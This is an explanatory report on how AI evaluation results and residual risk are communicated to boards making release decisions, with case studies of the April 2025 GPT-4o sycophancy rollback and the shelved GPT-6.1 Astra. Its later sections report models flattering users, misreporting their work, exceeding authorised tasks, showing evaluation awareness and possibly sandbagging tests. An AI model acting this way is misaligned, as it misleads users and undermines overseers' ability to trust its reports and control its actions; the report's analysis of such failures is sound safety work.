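The case for natural frequencies comes mainly from psychology experiments in which people calculate a probability from a test result. In one classic problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. To find the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer, people have to multiply and add percentages. In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or about 8%.

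For *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 15 problems like this to 60 students at the University of Salzburg. Each student attempted every problem twice, a week apart and in different formats. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working were right.

| Information in the problem | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
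|---|---|---|
| Base rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate | 16% | 46% |
| Shorter version with some of the arithmetic already done | 28% | 50% |

When given frequencies, doctors did about as well as the students. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that doctors answered correctly 46% of the time, and that the format helped in all four diagnostic tasks tested.

Later studies confirmed that frequencies help but found much lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and found that people did better with frequencies on average. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that McDowell and Jacobs's later published meta-analysis put the average success rate at 4% with probabilities and 24% with frequencies,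 so about three in four people still got the answer wrong with frequencies.

Weber and colleagues found that many people convert the counts back into percentages and then get the harder calculation wrong. They suspect people do this out of habit, because schools teach probability with percentages and fractions. Numeracy also affects how well people do. Evaluators who give leaders the right counts but leave them to calculate the risk should therefore expect many wrong answers.

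### Whether the results apply to executives

Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, tested the effect on business problems. They gave 259 management students and 181 executives seven minutes to solve two problems. In one problem, a company buys 30% of its material from supplier A and the rest from supplier B, and 15% of A's material and 10% of B's is defective. Participants had to work out the probability that a defective item came from A. The answer is 39%, because 45 of every 115 defective items come from A.

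| Group | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Management students | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| Junior executives (average age about 38) | 28.6% | 39.5% |
| Senior executives (average age 42) | 22.6% | 30.0% |

The students benefited greatly and the executives much less. Across all executives, the success rate rose from 26.6% to 36.2%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). A rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit, calculated from these figures, runs from slightly below zero to about 21 percentage points. Frequencies may still help executives, but the study gives no reason to expect the large effect seen in students. Hoffrage and colleagues speculate that executives rely more on intuition and experience than on arithmetic, though they note that experienced doctors showed no such pattern.

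The executives' mistakes could matter in a release decision. Even with frequencies, about 15% of their answers repeated the detection rate, which is how often the evidence appears when the suspected cause is present. In the 1,000-release example, someone making the same mistake would see that 30 of the 100 bad models pass and conclude that a model that passes has a 30% chance of being bad, about eight times the correct 3.6%.

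Knowing Bayes' rule, which gives the correct answer to all these problems, didn't seem to help. Of 91 students the researchers asked, 63 had heard of the rule and 11 could write it down, but the researchers found no link between knowing it and solving the problems. Teaching people to turn percentages into counts may work better. Hoffrage and colleagues cite a training study in which this doubled the share of correct answers compared with teaching the formula.

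A more basic difference is that participants in these experiments had to calculate the answer, whereas evaluators can calculate it for the board and include it in the briefing. Frequencies let the board check the answer and see what would change it. A director who doubts that only 100 in 1,000 releases would go badly can replace the 100 and redo the calculation. The experiments scored arithmetic, so they don't show whether people who receive frequencies make better decisions. Frequencies are still a sensible choice for a briefing, because they take only a line of text and nothing in these studies suggests that they make people's reasoning worse.

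The evidence for diagrams is less consistent. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a literature review, describes the results as mixed. McDowell and Jacobs also found that the advantage of frequencies shrank when both formats came with a visual aid, which may mean that diagrams and frequencies help readers in partly the same way.

### Words, numbers and trust

Verbal ratings are popular because they are short and don't overstate the writer's knowledge. The best evidence on how people read them comes from research on climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested sentences from the panel's reports on people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean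 probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term.

If board members read "very unlikely" the same way, they would think the risk higher than the evaluators meant, so vague words don't always cause false reassurance. The larger problem is that readers may assign different numbers to the same words without noticing. If one director takes "low risk" to mean one in a thousand and another takes it to mean one in ten, they could vote for the same release while their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

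Critics object that numerical estimates give a false impression of precision. An evaluator who has never measured how often a test catches bad models can still put "3.6%" on a slide, and the decimal makes it look measured. People also tend to copy numbers into other documents without the assumptions behind them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) support the objection in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They tried to put numbers on an AI safety argument and concluded that the absolute values were hard to trust.

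Defenders of numerical estimates reply that calling a risk "low" involves the same guess. Someone who calls a risk low enough for release must believe it is below some level, and leaving out the level only makes that belief harder to challenge. The company can also learn from a number that turns out to be wrong, whereas no outcome could show that "low" was wrong.

The objection is convincing against decimals and single figures, but much less so against numbers in general. "About 4 in 100, and possibly as many as 17" shows the uncertainty and still gives the reader more information than "low". When evaluators have no basis for a number, they should write that they can't estimate the risk, since "low" would also be a claim without evidence. Barrett and colleagues add that producing an estimate can improve a safety case even if nobody relies on the final figure.

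Reporting uncertainty as a numerical range seems to reduce trust very little, which may reassure evaluators who worry that the board will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The participants were members of the public reading about topics such as migration and global warming. Executives might react differently, since they may have to delay a product if the range is wide, and they can ask the evaluators for a narrower one.

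### Confidence in a safety case

Barrett and colleagues studied how to tell executives how much confidence to place in a safety case. A typical case ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They compared the writer of a safety case to a weather forecaster who predicts sun. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the next one. Confidence in a safety case is likewise a judgement about its argument. If confidence is low, the company hasn't established that the system is safe, but it hasn't shown that the system is dangerous either.

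They tried two ways of calculating this confidence on a small part of a safety case. It claims that the company would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. That requires three things:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days.
- The company takes the system offline within one more day.

Each of these three has one probability based on the evidence for it and another for an assumption behind that evidence. A seventh probability is for the assumption that connects the three to the overall claim. Barrett and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8.

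The product method multiplies all seven judgements, which gives 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 and so on), which total 1.5, and subtracts them from 1. The result is −0.5, which the method sets to zero. An executive could hear "17% confident" or "no confidence" from the same seven judgements.

The difference comes from assumptions about how the parts are related. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the parts are independent. Adding up the doubts gives the lowest possible confidence, however the parts are related. If the parts tend to hold or fail together, perhaps because the same team is responsible for all of them, confidence could be as high as 60%, the probability of the weakest part. The seven figures alone are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 60%.

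High confidence is also very hard to reach. For 95% confidence in this small part, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3% under either method, and a complete safety case has many more parts. Both methods also penalise thoroughness. Every extra claim that is at all uncertain lowers the score, so a team could raise it by writing a shorter, less careful case.

Barrett and colleagues therefore agree with Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who designed the methods, that such numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. In their example, one doubt is that conventional attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the system running might not follow the shutdown procedure. Resolving the first doubt would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving the second would raise it only to 0.20. This gives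 an executive a reason to pay for better monitoring evidence first, even if nobody trusts 0.17 as an absolute value.

For the executive's page, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with four separate ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among reviewers, and the numerical confidence. Separating the ratings prevents a strong argument from hiding weak evidence. Their sample diagram shows low numerical confidence, which they expect would rightly prompt questions. The reviewer can add a written statement explaining why the judgement is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence could prove them wrong. But the diagram is a proposal, and visual aids have had mixed results, which is a reason to follow Barrett and colleagues' advice and try it on decision-makers first.

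Some advise stating risks negatively, as "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm", because positive wording can encourage people to take risks. Patients, for example, accept a drug more readily when they are told the chance of having no side effects. But choosing words for their effect on a decision is also a way of steering it. It is fairer to give both counts, such as 30 cases that go badly and 810 that go well.

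### Declared assumptions

A board that can't get a trustworthy number can still ask what would have to be true for the evaluation to mean anything. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions, justify them and let outside experts review the justifications. For an existing model, a claim that it lacks dangerous abilities depends on three assumptions:

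- The evaluators have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real dangerous task.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

Claims about future models depend on more assumptions. For example, warning signs must appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to test for them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet justify this assumption, because no method predicts whether there will be a gap between the warning signs and the ability, or how long it will be.

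They consider the assumptions easier to defend when the danger is human misuse, because experts can study what attackers know, and evaluators can give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. The assumptions are harder to defend when the model itself might cause harm, because it could find a route that no human has thought of or deliberately do badly on the test.

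A list of assumptions shows leaders how a passing result could be wrong, which a probability doesn't. The list also stays useful after the decision, as METR's assumptions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did after OpenAI released Astra.

The proposal's weakness is its rule for assumptions that a developer can't justify. Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop in that case, at least for high-risk systems. Since they also believe that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, the rule would stop much of frontier AI development. Supporters may see that as the correct result, but a company that wants to continue has a strong incentive to overstate its justifications. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar danger in safety engineering, "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already planned.

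A board can reduce this danger by asking for a short list of assumptions and what would follow if each were wrong. For example, one item might be "If users can raise the model's score by 20 points with better software, it crosses the threshold." That gives the board something to check, whereas "We assume that the tests brought out the model's full abilities" is easy to write and ignore.

### Belief and plausibility

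A single probability doesn't show how well people understand a risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests adding two numbers. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports an outcome. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of the faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three.

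- **Belief that a star will come up:** 1/6, because you know of one face with a star.
- **Plausibility of a star:** 4/6, because only two faces are certainly blank.
- **Probability of a star:** 1/3, if you assume that the hidden faces have stars as often as the ones you saw.

He writes the evidence as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*), which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

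belief = *C*, plausibility = 1 − *N*, probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

The gap between belief and plausibility equals *I*. For the die it is 3/6, one sixth for each hidden face.

A die with two stars and four blanks, all of which you have seen, also has a 1/3 probability of landing on a star. If you had to bet now, you should bet the same on this die as on the partly hidden one. But if you could first turn over the partly hidden die, you might find that its true chance of a star is anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility therefore shows how much further investigation could change the estimate, which matters to a board that can either release now or pay for more tests.

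A board deciding on releases would treat two hypothetical models alike if it saw only that each had a 4% risk, even if evaluators had tested the first thoroughly and left half of the important questions about the second unanswered. The first model's triplet would be [0.04, 0.96, 0], so belief and plausibility would both be 4%. The second's would be [0.02, 0.48, 0.5], so belief would be 2% and plausibility 52%.

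Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking how probable an event is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He was writing about catastrophic AI risk and did not discuss release tests, but a board could ask the same questions. The answers can also show where people disagree. In one study he cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle hold the same belief of 0.05% and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe.

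The method becomes less convincing when someone combines several experts' answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If they assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may find these numbers as hard to estimate as probabilities. Leaders would do better to see each expert's triplet than a combined one.

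A high plausibility is also easy to misread. In the invented example, 52% means that the evaluators have ruled out less than half of the possibility of harm. A director who reads it as a 52% chance of harm would be far too pessimistic. Most boards would probably find the two questions in plain words more useful than the numbers.

### How current reports state confidence

Recent reports on frontier models combine several of these formats. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives some results as counts, such as malicious actions in 60 of 499 simulated runs. Counts let readers calculate the statistical uncertainty, and in this case the rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. The same card reports Apollo Research's inconclusive verdict on Astra's alignment in words, which works well because readers are unlikely to mistake the verdict for a pass.

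In its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gives a confidence interval for the model's time horizon but warns readers not to rely on it. The interval covers only chance variation under one rule for scoring the model's cheating, and the choice of rule affected the estimate more than chance did. A slide that read "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have misled its readers even though it looked careful.

None of these figures is a probability of harm after release, and research papers often provide even less information. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 articles about AI benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A company that copies a published benchmark's method may therefore have no error range to give its leaders. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a model's capabilities, the robustness of its behaviour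 and the developer's openness separately instead of merging them into one safety score. They also want researchers to fix the number of attack attempts in advance. A claim that a model resisted 95% of attacks means little without knowing how many attempts the attackers had.

### A one-page briefing

The following briefing applies these lessons to the 1,000-release example. All its details are invented.

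| Item | What the briefing tells the board |
|---|---|
| Outcome and period | The model causes an incident that seriously injures someone or costs more than $10 million, within 12 months of its release through the company's monitored service. |
| Base rate and its source | About 100 in 1,000 comparable releases would lead to such an incident. This estimate comes from the company's 40 releases before it adopted this evaluation, four of which went badly. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 24 in 100. |
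| Risk after the pass | The model passed. Of 1,000 such releases, 840 would pass. Of those 840, 30 would go badly and 810 would go well, so the risk is about 4 in 100. These counts are calculated, not observed. |
| Quality of the test | The evaluation caught 14 of 20 model copies with planted faults and passed 18 of 20 sound models. |
| Range under lower sensitivity | If the evaluation catches only 40 of 100 bad models, 60 of 870 passed models would go badly, or about 7 in 100. If the base rate is also 24 in 100, the risk is about 17 in 100. |
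| What was not tested | Tasks longer than eight hours, requests in languages other than English, and use with customers' own tools. |
| Past accuracy | The company has released 12 models that passed this evaluation, and one caused such an incident. That is compatible with a risk of 4 in 100, but also with a much higher one. |
| What would void the estimate | New tools or permissions, retraining on the test material, a change of graders, or clear signs that the model recognises the evaluation. |

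The briefing needs to explain why it uses 40% as the lower sensitivity. Catching 14 of 20 planted faults gives an estimate of 70%, but 20 cases are too few to rely on that figure alone, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The briefing goes slightly below this interval because real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

The past record of one incident in 12 models doesn't show that the estimate of 30 in 840 was too low. If that were the exact risk for each model, the chance of at least one incident would be about 35%. But the record provides little reassurance either, because the 95% confidence interval for the incident rate runs up to about 38%.

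The table also gives each count as a number out of 100, because most readers can compare 4 in 100 with 7 in 100 more easily than 30 of 840 with 60 of 870. It keeps the original counts so that a sceptical director can check the calculation.

The form works less well for a catastrophe that has never happened. The company would have to write in the base-rate row that no comparable cases exist, and the calculated risk would rest on expert judgement. The company could replace the risk figure with Lohn's two questions and a list of assumptions, and put any numerical estimate below them with the names of the people who made it.

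Before relying on a briefing page, the company can test whether people understand it. Barrett and colleagues recommend randomised trials with the intended readers, run by people who did not design the material. A small version would give half of a group of managers the full briefing and the other half a slide that reads "passed, low risk". Both groups would then estimate how many of 100 similar releases would go badly. If the managers who read the full briefing answer "none", the briefing has failed, even if it is complete.

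## How evaluation results enter the release decision

A board that knows how much risk remains after a model passes its evaluations still has to decide whether that risk is low enough to release the model. That depends on how bad the outcome would be and on what everyone loses by delaying the release.

### A threshold for holding a release

Write *p* for the probability of the bad outcome, *H* for its cost and *D* for the cost of delaying the release. Releasing now has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. If a delay would remove the danger, perhaps because the developer would find and fix the fault, the board should hold the release when

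*p* × *H* > *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/*H*

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as the delay, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. In the invented examples, the 3.6% risk after a pass is low enough for release, but the 22% risk is not. The 10% base rate is also above 5%, so a board without a test result should wait. A pass changes that decision because it brings the risk below the threshold. A test wouldn't affect the decision if none of its possible results could move the risk across the threshold.

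Boards will often get a range of risk estimates that includes the threshold. The decision then depends on the average risk, weighted by how plausible each estimate is. If the only possible figures are 3.6% and 22%, the average exceeds a 5% threshold when the higher figure has more than about an 8% chance of being right. The board can therefore have good reason to wait even if it thinks the higher figure is probably wrong.

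A delay may also reduce the risk without removing it. If a delay would lower the risk from 22% to 18%, the expected harm avoided would be 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 times the cost of the delay, so the delay alone isn't worth it. The board should then consider a longer pause, a restricted release or dropping the model.

### Where the rule fails

The rule puts delay and harm on one scale, but a company can end a delay whenever it likes and can't undo a death or retrieve stolen weights. The risk also accumulates across releases. A company that releases 20 models, each with a 4% risk of going badly, stays below the threshold every time but has a 56% chance that at least one release goes badly. Income from the other releases may cover a financial loss, but it can't make up for a mass-casualty attack.

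Very large harms also make the threshold too low for any test to support. If the harm would be a million times as bad as the delay, the threshold is one in a million. By the rule of three, the company would need about three million comparable releases without an incident to bring the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm down to that threshold.

A company may also count only its own losses. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the harm but all of the loss from delay. Its threshold then rises from 5% to 50%, so it would release the model with a 22% risk. Counting everyone's losses doesn't always favour caution, because users also lose out from a delay. But the people who would be harmed are often not the ones who would benefit, and the formula doesn't account for whether they agreed to the risk.

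The rule is least useful when nobody can defend the probability. In the earlier reference-class example, the risk after a pass was 0.7% or 5.6%, depending on which past releases counted as comparable. Those figures lie on opposite sides of a 5% threshold, so a team that wants to release could choose the class that gives 0.7% without stating anything false. The board can limit this by fixing the reference class and the ratio of harm to delay before it sees the results. If there is still no defensible number, the board can ask the evaluators to argue that the risk is below 5%, and hold the release if they can't.

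### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

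The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

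Experts at the company also talked to the model, in what staff call "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance.

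The company therefore had to decide whether to act on the good scores or on the unease of some experts. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out its GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

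The good A/B test result probably should have made OpenAI more worried about sycophancy. OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in these tests, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of rating. If people tend to like flattery, a sycophantic update is more likely than a sound one to do well in such a test, so the likelihood ratio of a good result is above 1.

Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account at the time, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI's account doesn't say how many earlier updates felt slightly off to some expert and turned out fine, and how much a doubt should count depends on that number. Suppose 2% of updates go badly and the experts have doubts about 80% of those. If they also have doubts about 20% of the good updates, an update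 they doubt has a 7.5% chance of going badly, which is above the 5% threshold. If they have doubts about 60% of the good ones, the chance is only 2.6%. A company could find out which is closer to the truth by recording its experts' verdicts before every release.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
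- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would announce small updates too, and explain their known limitations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results in pre-release tests. The model was due in October 2026, and the company announced the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

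Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement did not outweigh the failures. The two may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep a limit, but the reports don't establish that.

| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
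|---|---|---|
| Was the problem measured before release? | No | Yes |
| Main warning | Some experts' impressions | Worse results in internal tests |
| Evidence in favour of release | Good test scores and user reactions | Less giving up on hard tasks |
| Decision | Release, then withdrawal | No release |

The second decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise to let deception block a launch, but other changes could also help explain it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had been on sale for less than a month, so the company could keep selling it while working on a replacement. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents had broken into outside systems. Both circumstances would make delaying a release more attractive, even if the policy had not changed.

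The standard seems to have been partly relative to earlier models. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so a model that falls short of GPT-6 Astra could still be better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released. Comparing a model only with its predecessor can therefore block one that would have passed a few months earlier. It can also lower standards over time if each release is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before.

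OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after shelving 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back 6.1 partly because of how it told users about the work it had done. The released model has a similar weakness. According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more often leaves out known obstacles when it reports on its work. It also shows more signs of evaluation awareness. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a large improvement on 6.1, but without 6.1's scores and the level required for release, outsiders can't tell how much the model improved or whether OpenAI changed its standard.

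Nobody can check whether shelving 6.1 prevented any harm, because the model was never released. The outcome of the GPT-4o decision is known because that model was released. A company that reviews only the models it released will learn about the dangers it missed but very little about its false alarms.

### How a pass turns into reassurance

Under a fixed threshold, models with nearly the same score can be treated very differently. Suppose a model complies with 22% of dangerous requests and the cut-off is 20%. In a test of 200 prompts, it has about a 22% chance of scoring below the cut-off by luck. If the team can make trivial changes, test again with new prompts and stop at the first pass, three attempts give it a slightly better than even chance of passing. The board then hears that the model passed, but not about any earlier failures. Reporting every attempt would remove most of this problem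 with little extra work.

Summaries can mislead even when every statement in them is true. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have written that the update had passed all its blocking evaluations, because none of them tested for sycophancy. Summaries also go out of date. On 22 September 2026, almost three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the evaluation had been misconfigured. OpenAI disclosed the correction in its change log, but someone who had copied the old scores into a briefing would need to know to check there.

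Commercial pressure affects the decision through *D*. If a rival's launch makes delay seem twice as costly, the threshold in the simple rule rises from 5% to 10%, even though the model is no less dangerous. Part of the increase in the cost of delay may be real, but executives may give that cost too much weight because they feel it at once, in lost sales, while the harm is uncertain and may fall on somebody else.

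Showing that such pressure changed a particular decision is much harder. Fortune (2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who criticised OpenAI for giving deception a lower priority in its safety framework and wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI told the magazine that handling malicious persuasion through the terms of service seemed reasonable, partly because the risk is difficult to test before release. Etzioni was raising a suspicion, and the researcher's explanation would also account for the change. The circumstances of the GPT-6.2 release are equally ambiguous. Bloomberg notes that it came days before the stock-market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But OpenAI had faced much the same competition when it shelved GPT-6.1.

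After release, a pass could lead a company to monitor the model less closely. Suppose a bad outcome does 20 times as much harm as a delay when staff monitor well, and 60 times as much when they don't, because the problem lasts longer. With a risk of 3.6% after the pass, the expected harm is 0.7 times that of a delay with good monitoring and 2.2 times with poor monitoring. Without any evaluation, the risk would be 10%, and the expected harm with good monitoring would be 2.0 times that of a delay. A company that relaxed its monitoring because of the pass could therefore do slightly more harm than one that never ran the evaluation but monitored well.

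It is uncertain whether people behave like this. There is a similar worry about medical screening, where someone with a clear result might ignore a later symptom or take less care of their health. The evidence for such effects is limited and mixed, and patients are a poor model for a company with a monitoring team. This evidence is a reason to guard against the effect, but it doesn't provide a figure for the calculation. A simple precaution is to set the monitoring budget before the test results arrive, so that a pass can't reduce it.

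### What benchmark developers think their tests are for

Some of the results that reach a board come from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a fixed scoring method. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of them working in industry. Each interview lasted about an hour, and all took place between November 2025 and January 2026.

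The developers said that benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between models and hold companies to account. They often didn't know whether anyone used theirs for these purposes. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it.

Participants in industry did not use published benchmarks for consequential decisions about their own products. They relied on red-teaming, logs of real use and user feedback, and kept changing these tests as they learned more. One participant saw many benchmarks as publicity and said it was unclear what follows from a good or bad score, other than letting a company say its product is fine. Another worried that benchmarks give model developers "a false sense" of safety.

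Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. That developer expected models to learn any prompt once it was public, so it gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The others said they didn't update regularly because of the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of any sign that people were using their work. A board could ask for an estimated expiry date next to every benchmark score it receives.

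Experts can disagree even about which answers are correct. A developer who worked on mental health found that clinicians struggled to agree on which replies were harmful, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Some participants wanted to reduce this disagreement, while others thought a benchmark should record it because people in different places have different ideas of harm. A single percentage of "safe" replies doesn't show how often qualified people would disagree about them.

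Five interviews can't show how common these views are. Li and colleagues recruited participants mainly through their own contacts and social media, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. People who test for cyberattacks or biological weapons may work differently. The study is still useful evidence that the people who develop a test may not consider it fit for the decisions others base on it.

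Public benchmarks are open to everyone but less relevant to the product than internal tests, which stay closer to real use. Companies seldom let outsiders examine their internal tests. Li and colleagues want companies to publish at least a high-level description of their internal methods, and suggest that standards bodies collect information on who uses each benchmark.

### What the remedies can verify

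Outside evaluators can check whether a company ran its tests properly and whether its conclusions follow from the results. They can also run their own tests, which sometimes give different results. For example, OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's account of the system card, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines.

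thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. Different tests may also have measured different skills, and the published results don't settle which explanation is right. A board that had seen only OpenAI's results would not have known there was anything to explain.

An evaluator embedded in the company could see more, including abandoned tests, repeated attempts and how staff use a model before release. This would help most with selective reporting, and less with blind spots the evaluator shares with the company or a model that hides its behaviour from both. The evaluator can also become reluctant to criticise colleagues, so it matters who pays for the work, who can end it and whether the evaluator can publish unwelcome findings.

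Forecasts published before release let outsiders check whether a company's estimates deserve trust. The check is quick for common misbehaviour, as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 showed, but slow for rare incidents. If the true risk per release is 3.6%, a company has a 64% chance of releasing 12 models that passed evaluation without an incident. If the risk is 22%, the chance is about 5%. Twelve releases without an incident would therefore favour the lower figure by about 13 to 1, provided the models are similar enough to count together and somebody would have noticed an incident. The same record would provide almost no evidence about a risk as small as one in a million.

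A staged release gives a few people access first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users due to get access within days. Staging limits the harm a bad model can do before the company withdraws it. Suppose it cuts the expected harm by three quarters and causes a fifth of the loss that a full delay would. The next table gives the expected loss from each option, with the loss from a full delay set at 1 and the harm from a bad model at 20.

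| Option | Risk of 3.6% | Risk of 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Release in stages | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Hold the release | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With these invented figures, a staged release is the best choice at 3.6%, although the simple rule would have permitted a full release. At 22%, a staged release is far better than a full release but still worse than waiting.

The faults that a first stage can reveal depend on its size and length. If 1% of 10 million daily replies go to early users, that is 100,000 replies a day. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear about once a day. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million, the stage would have to last 300 days to give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Early users may also differ from later ones, and attackers may wait for wider access.

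Staff also have to look for the right problem. OpenAI had already tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users, and released it partly because of their reactions. A longer trial would not have helped unless the company had also measured sycophancy. A rollback works only while the developer controls the model, and it can't recall downloaded weights or information that users have already received.

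Written justifications are another kind of check. They include Anthropic's risk reports, the model reports in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. OpenAI's safety cases would come early enough to address harm during training and internal use, which a review just before release would miss.

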